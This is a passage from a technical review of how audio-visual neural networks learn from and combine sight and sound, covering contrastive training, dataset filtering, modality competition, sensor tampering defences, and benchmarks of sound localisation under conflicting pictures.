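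FactorCL, a method from Liang and colleagues, learns separate embeddings for the information two inputs share and the information private to each. It kept about 10 bits of the shared information and 7 bits or more of the private information. For the shared part, the training rewards agreement between the two inputs and penalises agreement that is irrelevant to the task. For the private part, it rewards information that is preserved in an altered copy of the same input and penalises overlap with the other input. Without labels, the method relies on the altered copies to indicate what is relevant to the task, so a developer has to choose alterations that preserve that information. Liang and colleagues suggest flipping an image instead of cropping it, which is sensible for matching captions but would ruin the training of a robot that has to tell left from right.

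The method helped most where one input contained information the other lacked. Without labels, it raised accuracy at detecting humour in talks from 50.1% to 60.5%, but only from 53.5% to 55.8% for sarcasm in television clips. With labels, it reached 69.9% on sarcasm, while classifiers that used only the shared embeddings or only one input's private embeddings reached at most 59.4%. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to contradictions between people's words and the video, which a model can detect only if it uses both.

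Whether sight and sound match is information of the same kind. In the dog-and-car collection, 10% of barks and 10% of engine sounds come with the wrong picture, so the sound alone gives no clue to a mismatch. Neither does the picture alone, but the two together show whether they match. For this question, the formula for $S$ gives −0.47 bits. The theorem equates $S$ with the information left in the embeddings, which cannot be negative, so its assumptions do not hold here. Embeddings that keep only "dog" and "engine" are enough to detect a picture of a dog paired with an engine sound, but not a picture of one dog paired with another dog's bark.

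A model trained to match three inputs, such as pictures, sounds and text, two at a time can fail to learn a relation that involves all three. *The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model on artificial data in which the third signal depended on whether the first two differed. The model stayed at chance, about 3%, while one that also matched each input with a combination of the other two learned the relation. By the same reasoning, a model could not learn the caption "these do not match" by matching it with sounds and pictures separately.

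Work from the past two years reports similar losses in models meant for real recordings. *Can Sound Replace Vision in LLaVA With Token Substitution?* (2025) reports that aligning audio embeddings with visual ones made it easier to find the matching image, but models that kept more of the original audio detail wrote better captions. *CodeBind* (2026) gives each sense its own embedding alongside a shared one. Using both together worked better than ImageBind, an earlier model with one shared space, for finding similar items within a single sense. These results concern searching and captioning, so they are only indirect evidence about conflict, but they are relevant because a robot whose senses disagree depends on detail that only one of them can supply.

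### Single-channel sound has no left or right

The most useful detail of that kind is the direction of the sound, which most training recordings lack. If two microphones are 17 cm apart, about the distance between human ears, a sound from the far left reaches the left one about half a millisecond before the right one. With a head between them, the sound is also louder at the left one. A single-channel recording preserves neither difference, so a bark from the left is recorded almost identically to the same bark from the right. A model can't learn to recover the direction from that sound, whatever its training objective.

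*SIREN* (2026) notes that most consumer videos have only one audio channel, because recording sound as two ears would hear it usually takes special microphones. Developers who want a lot of data therefore accept single-channel sound. In *Learning Spatially Aware Audio-Visual Features from Videos with Mono Audio*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list two well-known spatial collections with 5 and 246 hours of video, compared with 560 hours in the single-channel VGGSound. They confirmed in tests that models trained on single-channel sound match sights and sounds well by meaning but fail when the task depends on where a sound comes from.

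They add the missing directional information artificially. One model finds the object making the sound in each video, another estimates how far away it is, and a renderer then produces two-channel sound that appears to come from that spot. Jia and colleagues similarly simulated stereo sound for still images.

Yang and colleagues also add a new kind of mismatch. If a dog is in the centre of a frame and the program cuts off the left 40%, the dog ends up a sixth of the way across what remains. The sound still comes from the centre, so it no longer matches the dog's position, though the picture and sound are still of the same dog. For the matching example, the program trims 20% from each side, which removes the same amount of the frame but keeps the dog in the centre. The contrastive loss then treats the shifted frames as extra wrong answers. The resulting model was better than earlier ones at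 detecting such mismatches, both on the kind of video it had trained on and on unfamiliar video.

This objective comes closer than the others to what a robot needs, but the direction of the sound is still derived from the picture. If the first model picks the wrong dog as the source of a bark, the renderer places the bark on that dog and the training treats the result as correct. The pipeline also discards videos in which the source is out of view, so the network never trains on a bark from behind a parked car.

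### How filtering changes the score

Developers filter their collections for agreement in other ways too. To build VGGSound, Chen, Xie and colleagues (*VGG-Sound*, 2020) started with a million YouTube videos and a list of 600 sounds that a viewer could recognise by sight. An image classifier first checked that something associated with the sound was visible, which left 550,000 videos. An audio classifier then rejected clips with unwanted background sounds. For example, it rejected clips of barking dogs if they contained speech or music, but allowed music in clips of bass guitars. After further checks, partly by hand, 200,000 clips of 309 sounds remained.

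Lee and colleagues built ACAV100M without a list of sounds. Their program grouped clips by how they looked and, separately, by how they sounded, then built up a selection in which a clip's visual group gave as much information as possible about its sound group. They also tried ranking clips with a contrastive score, but this was less robust to noisy videos, and training the scorer required the kind of well-matched clips it was meant to find.

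Neither kind of filter is perfect. *Dense-Localizing Audio-Visual Events in Untrimmed Videos* (2023) found that many of the full-length videos from which VGGSound's clips came had unrelated music or narration. Still, if a filter removed 90% of the crossed clips from the dog-and-car collection, the ideal score for a dog with a bark would rise only from 0.59 to 0.68, but the score for a car with a bark would fall from −1.61 to −3.82.

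Whether filtering out the crossed clips does harm depends on how they arose. If their sounds came from things outside the frame, the filter improves the score. In a collection where every clip had one source, the ideal score would be the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood under one source and the likelihood under two, which is the comparison Bayes' rule requires. The filter distorts only the prior, because the collection no longer shows how often sounds come from elsewhere. But if the crossed clips showed barking toys, the filter has removed real events, and a robot that meets such a toy will be more likely to look in the wrong place.

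In *Not All Pairs Align*, Emara, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep weakly matched clips but reduce their influence. One model captions the picture, another captions the sound, and a language model rates how well the captions agree, from 0 to 1. In one example, a man swings a golf club while a male voice speaks, and the rating is 0.23. After a warm-up period, training gradually begins to weight clips by these ratings. This weighting improved audio-visual search with all three contrastive methods the researchers tested. They also found that methods for separating shared from private information, including FactorCL, did not solve the problem of weakly matched clips in audio-visual search.

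Captions that match can still describe different dogs, though. Emara and colleagues give the language model an example of good agreement in which one caption describes a dog chasing a ball across a park and the other describes a dog barking outdoors. They rate the pair 0.91, although neither caption shows that it is the same dog. VGGSound's filters would also pass a clip of a silent dog with another dog's bark, since the right kind of animal is visible and there is no speech or music.

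### Do the mismatched examples already teach conflict?

Contrastive training shows a network many mismatched pairs, but most are easy to reject. If VGGSound's 309 classes were equally common, only about one random pairing in 309 would combine a sound and a picture from the same class. The network can reject nearly all the others without using place or timing.

The network learns little even when training happens to pair a dog with another dog's bark. In the dog-and-car collection, a quarter of all random pairings are like this, and the program labels each one a mismatch. Yet the ideal score for a dog with a bark is 0.59. A network that receives a still image and one channel of sound cannot tell these pairs from real matches, so the best it can do is treat them alike.

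A model may learn to reject mismatches largely as a by-product of learning which sights and sounds go together. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) describes a model trained without a contrastive loss that could still match sounds to their videos, and videos to their sounds, far more often than chance, though less accurately than the best models trained explicitly to align the two.

Training with better mismatches helps. In Van den Oord and colleagues' work on speech alone, a classifier using their network's features identified 65.2% of speech sounds when the wrong answers in the network's training came from the same recording, and 57.3% when they came only from other recordings. Owens and Efros applied the same idea to sight and sound by shifting soundtracks, and Yang and colleagues did so by cropping frames. With enough such examples, a network might learn to detect most conflicts of place, time and meaning.

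Detecting a conflict is nearly all a robot needs if its job is to report one. If its job is to turn toward the sound, it also has to weigh the possible explanations against the cost of each mistake. With $h$ standing for an explanation, such as a second source or a faulty microphone, and $u$ for an action, the best choice is the one that minimises

$$\sum_h p(h \mid a,v)\,\text{cost}(u,h)$$

The mismatched examples supply neither quantity. To learn how to act when sight and sound disagree, a network needs mismatched pairs that come with the right response. Random pairings cannot provide these, because their sights and sounds never occurred together in a situation a robot could respond to.

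## How combining the senses lets one override the other

Even when both encoders recognise their inputs correctly, the network has to merge the results into one answer. If the camera shows a car and the microphone picks up a bark, that answer may be "car", with no sign that the sound indicated anything else.

### Adding the scores

The simplest way to combine two senses is to classify the input from each one separately and add the scores. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so adding them multiplies the odds.

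Suppose a robot has only two possible answers, "car" and "dog", and the two are equally common. The picture favours "car" by 99 to 1, and the sound favours "dog" by 9 to 1. The combined odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{car}\mid a,v)}{p(\text{dog}\mid a,v)} = \frac{99}{1}\times\frac{1}{9} = 11$$

The robot therefore outputs "car" with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. No one could tell from that probability alone that the senses disagreed, because quite different inputs can produce the same value.

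| What the robot receives | Picture, car to dog | Sound, car to dog | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear car and a clear bark | 99 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 |
| A fairly clear car and silence | 11 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| A blurred car and a faint engine | 3.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

If the next part of the system receives only the total, it cannot tell a conflict from a missing sense or from weak agreement.

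The 92% figure is correct if a single object produced the sight and the sound, and if an error in one sense doesn't make an error in the other more likely. One of the senses must then be wrong, probably hearing. Perhaps the car has a squeaky fan belt that sounds like a bark. The odds must also be realistic. If the vision network is overconfident and the picture really favours "car" by only 9 to 1, the two senses cancel out and the robot should have no preference.

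Adding the scores is appropriate only if there is one object. If there might be two, the robot should first compare how well each explanation accounts for the evidence, as in Körding and colleagues' model. With one object, the evidence has a relative likelihood of ½(0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.054. With two unrelated objects, each equally likely to be a car or a dog, it is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The evidence therefore favours two objects by 4.6 to 1. If the robot considered one object and two objects equally likely beforehand, it should now be 82% sure that there are two. It should also give a probability of about 75% that a dog made the sound, compared with only 8% from adding the scores.

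Some systems average the two probabilities instead of multiplying the odds. In this example, averaging gives "car" 54.5%, which at least reflects uncertainty. But the average would also be 54.5% if a dark picture and a muffled sound each gave "car" 54.5%, so it doesn't show whether the two senses conflict or both inputs are unclear.

Combining the senses still helps when they agree. Koutoupis and colleagues tested their model on degraded pictures of handwritten digits, paired with recordings of the same digits over background noise. It identified 39.7% of the digits from sound, 64.6% from the pictures and 71.2% from both.

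### Joining features

Many networks combine the senses earlier, by joining the two embeddings end to end before classifying them. This seems to preserve more information, but it doesn't always change the calculation. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, point out that a linear classifier, which only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can be split into two parts:

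$$f(x) = W^a\varphi^a + W^v\varphi^v + b$$

Here $\varphi^a$ and $\varphi^v$ are the sound and picture embeddings, $W^a$ and $W^v$ are the weights on them, and $b$ is a constant. The first term depends only on the sound and the second only on the picture, so the network still adds the class scores from the two senses.

Such a classifier cannot even learn to report whether sight and sound match. Write $A$ for the sound's contribution to the "match" score and $V$ for the picture's. Then

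$$[A(\text{bark}) + V(\text{dog})] + [A(\text{engine}) + V(\text{car})] = [A(\text{bark}) + V(\text{car})] + [A(\text{engine}) + V(\text{dog})]$$

The left side is the total score of the two matched pairs, and the right side is the total score of the two mismatched pairs. Because the totals are equal, the classifier cannot score both matched pairs above both mismatched pairs. Contrastive models avoid this problem by multiplying the embeddings. The fusion network in *Look, Listen and Learn* also avoids it, because it has an extra layer that can respond to combinations of features.

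### Gates and attention

Other designs let one sense adjust how the network processes the other. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) uses a network with a separate branch for each input and connections between the branches at several layers. At each connection, the network summarises the features from both branches and uses the summary to calculate a multiplier between 0 and 2 for each feature. One input can therefore nearly switch off a feature of the other or double its strength.

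Attention works on smaller pieces of the input. To combine a bark with an image, the network scores how relevant each patch of the image is to the sound, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the patches' features. If there are only two patches and the one showing a car scores 3 points higher than the one showing the road, the car gets 95% of the weight.

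In the standard form of attention, the weights add up to 1 even when no patch shows anything that could have barked, so the network still takes in visual features, and most of them may come from the car. Designers usually add these features to the original audio features, which keeps the bark available to later layers. But whether those layers use it depends on how the network was trained.

### Why one sense comes to dominate during training

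In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that a network that receives both sight and sound often does worse than one that receives only sight, even though it could ignore the sound by setting the weights on it to zero. They trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in about 240,000 video clips. The network with only vision classified 72.6% of new clips correctly, compared with 71.4% for the network with vision and sound. Adding a third input, which recorded how each part of the image moved, reduced the score to 70.0%.

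The combined networks did better than the vision network on the training clips and worse on new ones, so they were overfitting, or learning details that did not carry over. Wang and colleagues found that the inputs overfitted at different rates, with sound the worst. Neither gates nor attention helped. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when the researchers gave each sense its own classifier and loss, and gave more weight to whichever loss was producing improvements that carried over to new clips. The sound therefore contained useful information that ordinary training had not used.

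Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call the greedy learner hypothesis. A network starts to rely on whichever input it can learn from fastest, and then stops learning to use the other. They tested this with pairs of visual inputs, not with sound. To measure how much one branch of a network relied on the other input, they replaced the features arriving from that input with their average over the training set, and calculated the relative loss of accuracy:

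$$u = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

$A$ is the branch's accuracy with the real features and $A'$ is its accuracy with the averages. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour.

As a control, Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same input. Across many training runs, the difference in how much the networks relied on each copy averaged out to about zero. With two different inputs, the average difference ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale that goes up to 1. This suggests that networks consistently rely more on certain inputs, as the hypothesis predicts.

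One experiment comes close to testing what happens when two inputs conflict. Each example paired a grey image of a digit with a coloured one. The colour was a good clue to the digit in training but a poor one in testing, so it could suggest a 3 when the shape was clearly a 7. A network that received only the grey images got 99% right, while one that received both got 45%. The second network had learned the easy colour clue and kept following it when the shape contradicted it.

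Wu and colleagues then tried a training method that monitors how fast the network learns from each input and gives extra practice on the slower one. Accuracy rose to 91%. The grey branch of the retrained network got 99% right by itself. The remaining errors arose because the network averaged that branch's output with the coloured branch's, which could override the right answer even though balanced training had produced a good encoder for each input.

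### How the leading sense holds back the other

Peng and colleagues use the training equations to explain the imbalance. At each step, the training program adjusts both encoders using a shared error signal. For the correct class, this signal is the probability the network assigns to that class using both senses, minus 1.

Suppose the sound encoder has learned nothing yet and gives the correct answer a probability of 50%. Trained alone, it would receive an error signal of −0.5. If vision already gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the combined probability is also 99%, and the sound encoder receives a signal of only −0.01, which is 50 times weaker.

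Training on matched pairs encourages the network to rely on vision, because the picture nearly always fits the sound and leaves few errors for the sound encoder to correct. If the training set included many clips that clearly showed the wrong object, and the network were trained to identify the sound, relying on vision would cause large errors on those clips. Those errors would give the sound encoder a strong training signal in the cases where the robot has to rely on sound.

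Peng and colleagues checked whether this under-training occurs in audio-visual networks. They trained a network on VGGSound, froze its encoders and trained a new classifier on each. The combined network was more accurate than a network with either sense alone, yet each of its encoders was worse than one trained separately. High combined accuracy can therefore hide weak encoders. The gap between the jointly and separately trained encoders was larger for vision, which they attribute to VGGSound being built around sounds.

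One remedy compares how much probability the network assigns to the correct answers based on each sense. If one sense is ahead by a ratio $\rho$, the program multiplies the updates to that sense's encoder by $1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The program also adds random noise to the updates, because reducing them can make a network generalise less well.

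Which sense wins may also depend partly on chance. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved this for a simple network that adds the features from two inputs. Every class has a characteristic feature in each input, and the network starts with random weights. Early in training, how strongly the network detects a feature grows at a rate roughly proportional to a power of its current strength, so a small initial lead for one input's feature becomes a large one.

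For example, suppose each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength, and two features start at strengths of 0.011 and 0.010. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1. The network's answers are then improving quickly, so the error signal that would have trained the second feature fades.

The two inputs compete separately for each class, so a network might come to recognise dogs mainly by sight and cars mainly by sound. Even an input with much weaker features has some chance of winning a class. In Huang and colleagues' model, the combined network's error rate is a weighted average of the two single-input networks' error rates. If the error rate is 2% with pictures alone and 6% with sound alone, and each input wins half of the classes, the combined network's error rate is 4%, twice that of pictures alone.

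The proof covers a very simple network, and Huang and colleagues' experiment used product images and text. In that experiment, the image encoder from the combined network scored zero on some classes that a separately trained image network could partly recognise.

### Later tests of the explanation

If competition in training is the problem, methods that reduce it should raise accuracy. *AIM* (2025) compared several such methods with ordinary joint training on three video collections, and every method did better on all three. Its own method raised accuracy by 13.85% on CREMA-D, which shows actors expressing emotions, and by 7.36% on Kinetics-Sounds, which shows actions that people can both see and hear.

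These gains show that ordinary training leaves useful information unused, but not why. *MILES* (2025) lists random starting weights, differences in learning speed, and differences in how well each sense generalises as possible causes. Slowing learning in the leading sense might help with any of them. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) proposes training each sense separately first, so that neither has a head start. Newer proposals for balancing the senses include *MSCR* (2026) and *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026).

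Balanced training would not resolve conflicts between the senses. If it made hearing as confident as vision, a clear view of a car would favor "car" by 99 to 1, a clear bark would favor "dog" by 99 to 1, and the combined odds would be even. The correct description of the scene, a visible car and a barking dog, would still not be among the robot's options.

### The dominant sense varies between models

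Neither sense is always more informative than the other. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) gives football as an example where the picture is more informative, and blowing wind as one where the sound is.

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models using VGGSounder, a relabelled version of VGGSound's test clips. People marked everything they could see or hear in each clip as visible, audible or both. In 48% of the clips, the original label did not describe something both visible and audible, despite the filters VGGSound's developers had used.

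Four of the models turn clips into embeddings and had extra training on VGGSound. The other seven, including older versions of Google's Gemini, are foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that answer questions in words. The first three columns of numbers give F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a model finds correct labels and fall when it gives wrong ones. The last two columns give the percentage of clips that a model got right using one sense but wrong using both.

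| Model | Sound only | Video only | Both | Right with sound, wrong with both | Right with video, wrong with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned on VGGSound** | | | | | |
| CAV-MAE | 39.5 | 38.9 | 47.2 | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| DeepAVFusion | 29.1 | 23.3 | 41.8 | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Equi-AV | 33.7 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| AV-Siam | 38.1 | 39.8 | 43.7 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| **Foundation models** | | | | | |
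| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.2 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.9 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 40.8 | 50.3 | 53.7 | 14.5% | 5.4% |
| Unified-IO 2 | 37.7 | 30.5 | 50.1 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| PandaGPT | 18.6 | 19.4 | 21.6 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| OLA | 48.5 | 26.5 | 46.0 | 17.3% | 6.2% |

Five of the seven foundation models did better with video than with sound, although the difference was tiny for PandaGPT. Three of the four tuned models did better with sound, although the difference was small for CAV-MAE. The pattern fits Peng and colleagues' finding that training on VGGSound favours hearing. But OLA, a foundation model, did far better with sound, so a model's type does not determine which sense it handles better.

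A low score on sound alone could just mean that a model is bad at recognising sounds. The last two columns are better evidence of one sense overriding the other, because the model had already identified something in the clip correctly. In 17.3% of clips, OLA answered correctly from the sound alone but wrongly once the video was added. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash have low figures in that column partly because they recognised so few sounds. Zverev and colleagues did not construct the clips to contain conflicts, so the added input may have been contradictory, irrelevant or distracting.

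### Swapping the picture or the sound in captioning

Replacing one input is a more direct test. In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested LAVCap, a model that writes captions for clips with sound. They replaced the picture or the sound with a blank input, noise, or material from another clip. The table shows LAVCap's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles ones written by people.

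| Picture | Sound | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.805 |
| Black | Original | 0.685 |
| From another clip | Original | 0.566 |
| Original | Silence | 0.333 |
| Original | From another clip | 0.140 |

Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that LAVCap is strongly biased towards sound. But the human captions in this test mostly describe sounds, so the task largely requires following the sound. When the sound came from another clip, even a perfect listener would have described the new sound and scored badly against the original caption.

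Swapping in pictures that did not fit the sound lowered LAVCap's score by 30%, although a system that understood the sound perfectly would have ignored them. Black pictures lowered the score by only 15%, so a test with the camera covered would have underestimated the effect of a clear but mismatched picture.

The researchers then trained LAVCap on captions that covered both the sound and the picture. It scored 0.665 on new test captions of the same kind, but only 0.049 with the wrong picture and 0.137 with the wrong sound. They interpret this as more balanced use of the senses, but the test captions had also changed, so a model that accurately described the sound would now lose points for any details of the original picture it left out.

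The retrained model also scored just 0.018 with a black picture, although the sound was intact. It seems to have become dependent on both inputs rather than able to judge which one to use.

### Speech recognisers and the McGurk effect

Adding a picture can worsen performance even when it matches the sound. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, tested five systems that transcribe speech from a voice and a video of the speaker's lips. On the usual test, the systems got at most 1.5% of words wrong. When Lin and colleagues tested them on a new set of clips with a similar mix of speakers, head angles, noise levels and clip lengths, error rates rose to between 14.0% and 23.5%.

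Three of the five made fewer errors on the new clips when given only the sound. Whisper-Flamingo's error rate was 16.6% with sound alone and 18.6% with sound and video, Llama-AVSR's was 15.3% and 16.5%, and USR's was 21.0% and 21.5%. Whisper-Flamingo and Llama-AVSR use a separately trained network for each condition, so the video may not account for the whole difference in their results, but USR uses the same network for both conditions.

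Only Auto-AVSR clearly benefited from the video, which lowered its error rate from 16.4% to 14.0%. Its training data included clips from the same source as the new test, which may have made the faces easier to interpret.

The lips and voices in these clips came from the same recordings, so the experiment did not test for the McGurk effect, in which people hear a third syllable when the lips and the voice disagree.

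Adding scores can produce a third syllable too. Suppose the sound gives "pa" 70%, "ta" 29% and "ka" 1%, while the lips give "ka" 70%, "ta" 29% and "pa" 1%. If the three syllables are equally common, multiplying and rescaling these probabilities gives "ta" about 86%. Neither sense ranked "ta" first, yet its combined probability is higher than the 70% each sense gave its top choice. This example is only arithmetic and doesn't show that any of the five recognisers would behave this way.

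### Tampering with one input

A system that adds scores is also vulnerable to someone who can alter just one of its inputs, because the sum doesn't limit how much each sense can contribute. If an altered picture favours "car" by 100,000 to 1 and a genuine sound favours "dog" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are still 100 to 1 for "car". Altering a robot's input could be as simple as playing a recorded shout through a loudspeaker.

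A system with two senses isn't necessarily safer than a system with one. Much depends on which sense dominates. Wu and colleagues' gesture network barely used colour when it had depth data, so altering the colour video should have had little effect on its depth branch. False depth data could have done much more damage.

One defence is to cap the odds each sense can contribute. With a cap of 9 to 1, the altered picture and the genuine sound would cancel out, and the robot could stop or gather more information. The cap also makes the robot less certain when its senses agree. If sight and sound both favoured "car" by 99 to 1, the combined odds would be 81 to 1 instead of 9,801 to 1.

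Another defence is to compare the sources and ignore the one that conflicts with the rest. Comparing two sources can reveal a conflict but not which source is false. With three, the system can identify the false one, provided that only one is corrupted and the other two agree. Koutoupis and colleagues report that their model, which learns from combined inputs as well as single ones, was more stable than earlier models when an input was corrupted or uninformative.

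A robot's sensors can disagree even when all of them are working correctly. If a dog barks behind a parked car, the camera and depth scanner would detect the car, and the microphone would pick up the dog. Ignoring the sensor that disagrees with the other two makes sense if something has gone wrong with it, but here the robot would discard its only evidence of the dog.

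## Locating a sound when the picture misleads

To turn toward a dog barking behind a parked car, a robot must prioritize its microphones over its camera. Jia and colleagues tested how well people and ten models locate sounds, using pictures that sometimes showed the right kind of animal in the wrong place.

Jia and colleagues' study exists in two versions. In the first, they retrained an existing model, IS3, on simulated stereo sound. In the second, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, they instead present a new model, EchoPin. The detailed figures for people, IS3 and the retrained models come from the first version.

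### How a model points at a sound

IS3 turns the sound into one embedding, $a$, and the picture into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. It then compares the sound with every region using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For the region in row $i$ and column $j$, with embedding $v_{ij}$, the score is

$$h_{ij} = \frac{a \cdot v_{ij}}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert v_{ij}\rVert}$$

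These scores form a heat map over the picture, and the model chooses the point with the highest score. It always chooses a point, even if nothing in the picture could have made the sound.

Suppose a model scores how well a bark matches each region of an image, and gives 0.7 to the dog, 0.4 to the cat and 0.1 to the sofa. The model then locates the sound at the dog. If the bark actually comes from the cat's position, a single audio channel contains no information that could raise the cat's score above the dog's.

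Stereo sound could help locate a source when the picture misleads, but only if the embeddings of the sound and of the matching image region both include a position, such as "left". IS3's vision encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Its embeddings therefore mostly describe what a region contains, with only weak clues to where the region is.

### The test pictures and sounds

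Jia and colleagues built a collection called AudioCOCO by pairing photographs from MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, with sounds from VGGSound. They chose 12 kinds of object that make noise, including people, dogs, trains and keyboards. They made 1,003,747 pairs from 7,284 photographs and 720 sound clips. They called an object small if it filled up to 5% of the picture, medium if 5–15%, and large if 15–30%.

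To make the stereo sound, the researchers used a model to estimate how far away each object in the photograph was. They then placed a virtual loudspeaker at the object's position in a 3D simulator, facing a virtual listener whose ears were 17 cm apart. The simulator calculated the sound that would reach each ear.

The table shows the six conditions, using a bark as the example.

| Condition | What the picture shows | Where the bark comes from |
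|---|---|---|
| Congruent | One dog | The dog |
| Conflicting visual cue | A silent dog and a cat | The cat |
| Absent visual cue | A cat but no dog | The cat |
| Audio only | Plain grey or random noise | A random position |
| Vision only | One dog | Nowhere, because silence or noise replaces it |
| Several objects | Two to five dogs | One of the dogs |

Jia and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For audio accuracy, an answer is correct if it falls inside the outline of the object making the sound. For vision accuracy, any object of the right kind counts, so pointing at the wrong one of three dogs is still correct. The vision-only condition has no right answer, so any object from the 12 noisy kinds counts towards vision accuracy.

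Fifteen people wearing stereo headphones completed 4,050 trials. Each person first used the arrow keys to move a sound until it seemed to come from a white dot on the screen, and the program adjusted later sounds to suit that person's hearing. They then judged whether sounds came from the left or right half of the screen, and anyone who scored below 83% repeated the adjustment. In the main experiment, a six-second clip looped while the person had up to 20 seconds to click where the sound seemed to be.

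### People and models under conflict

The table gives audio accuracy, in per cent, from the first version.

| Condition | People, medium objects | IS3, medium objects | People, large objects | IS3, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 56.6 | 13.5 | 69.3 | 31.0 |
| Conflicting visual cue | 39.5 | 7.9 | 47.1 | 14.5 |
| Absent visual cue | 35.3 | 11.0 | 41.2 | 20.8 |
| Audio only, grey picture | 30.3 | 5.2 | 45.6 | 9.4 |
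| Audio only, noise picture | 28.8 | 5.4 | 44.9 | 10.7 |
| Random pointing | 9.5 | 9.5 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that IS3 falls to near chance when the visual cue conflicts with the sound or is absent. That is true for medium objects, but the drop was small because IS3 was only four points above chance when sight and sound agreed. The results for large objects are more informative, because conflict cut IS3's accuracy by more than half, to well below chance.

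A score below chance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the silent dog drew the model away from the cat. IS3 also scored below chance on grey pictures, which contain nothing to mislead it, so it may favour certain parts of any picture.

A better test is to compare the conflict and absent-cue conditions. In both, the bark comes from an animal that doesn't bark, but only the conflict pictures contain a silent dog. With medium objects, all eight models that Jia and colleagues tested without retraining did worse under conflict. CAVP, for example, scored 7.0% under conflict and 10.2% with the cue absent, and AVSegformer scored 7.1% and 9.8%. The differences are small but consistent, which suggests that a visible dog biases these models toward choosing it as the source of the sound.

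People showed the opposite pattern, scoring slightly higher under conflict than without the cue. If the trials were spread evenly over conditions and sizes, each human score for a given size is based on about 225 trials. The 4.2-point difference for medium objects would then be smaller than its standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 17-point drop from congruent to conflict would be 3.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real even though trials from the same person are not independent.

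People may have done worse under conflict mainly because they lost the help of a matching picture, rather than because the silent dog misled them. They did even worse by ear alone, with a grey picture. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a cat in the picture gives people an outline to click on once they have heard roughly where the bark is, and a grey picture doesn't.

### How much of the failure is missing input

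People heard stereo sound, while every model except one retrained version of IS3 received a single channel. Jia and colleagues made the conflict trials by moving the sound in a congruent trial to a different object. A model with one channel receives almost the same input in both trials, apart from a possible change in loudness. It will usually give the same answer to both, which can be right in only one of them.

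This means that if a listener has no access to direction, its accuracies in the congruent and conflict conditions can't add up to much more than 100%. People's scores for large objects add up to 116.4%, so they must have used direction. For medium objects the total is 96.1%, which doesn't show whether they used it.

A single-channel model that had learned perfectly from matched recordings would still point at the dog every time, scoring 100% on congruent trials and 0% on conflict trials. That is its best guess, because single-channel sound gives it no measurement of direction to weigh against the picture. A low score on conflict trials is therefore weak evidence that a model has a poor rule for handling conflict. Playing the same single-channel sound to people would have shown how much of their advantage came from hearing with two ears.

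Missing direction explains only some of these failures. A single channel is enough to tell a bark from a meow, but some models ignore even this difference. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *The Hearing Impairment Phenomenon in Audio-Visual Sound Source Localization*, found that existing networks pick out a particular object in a picture whatever sound they receive. They built three collections of mismatched sounds and pictures to measure this tendency.

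Jia and colleagues' vision-only condition supports the same conclusion. With silence instead of a bark, IS3 pointed at one of the 12 kinds of object that make sounds in 32.0% of trials with medium objects, against 9.5% for random pointing. With random noise, the figure rose to 58.0%. The model seems to have learned which objects usually make sounds, and it points at them even without a matching sound.

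That habit also affects the absent-cue condition, where the sound always comes from a typically noisy kind of object. A model that ignored the sound and pointed at such objects could still beat chance, so IS3's 11.0% there isn't evidence that it uses the sound.

### What retraining on stereo sound changed

Jia and colleagues retrained two versions of IS3 on AudioCOCO. For the first, they averaged the two audio channels into one. For the second, they added a layer that merges the channels before the audio encoder, so the network could learn from the differences between them.

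The stereo version of IS3 was much more accurate than the original when sight and sound agreed. In the first version of the study, it scored 19.3% for small objects and 52.2% for large ones, compared with 4.3% and 31.0% for the original. For medium objects, it scored 14.7% under conflict and 18.3% with the cue absent, both above the 9.5% expected by chance. But conflict still reduced its accuracy more than an absent cue did. Jia and colleagues also show cases where it missed the source because something else filled much of the picture.

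Some evidence suggests that the stereo sound influenced the stereo model's answers. Two ears (or two microphones) side by side give much better information about left and right than about up and down. People's clicks were within 6° of the source horizontally in 52.1% of trials and vertically in 31.5%. The stereo model was also more accurate horizontally than vertically, though the difference was smaller, and models with single-channel sound didn't show this pattern.

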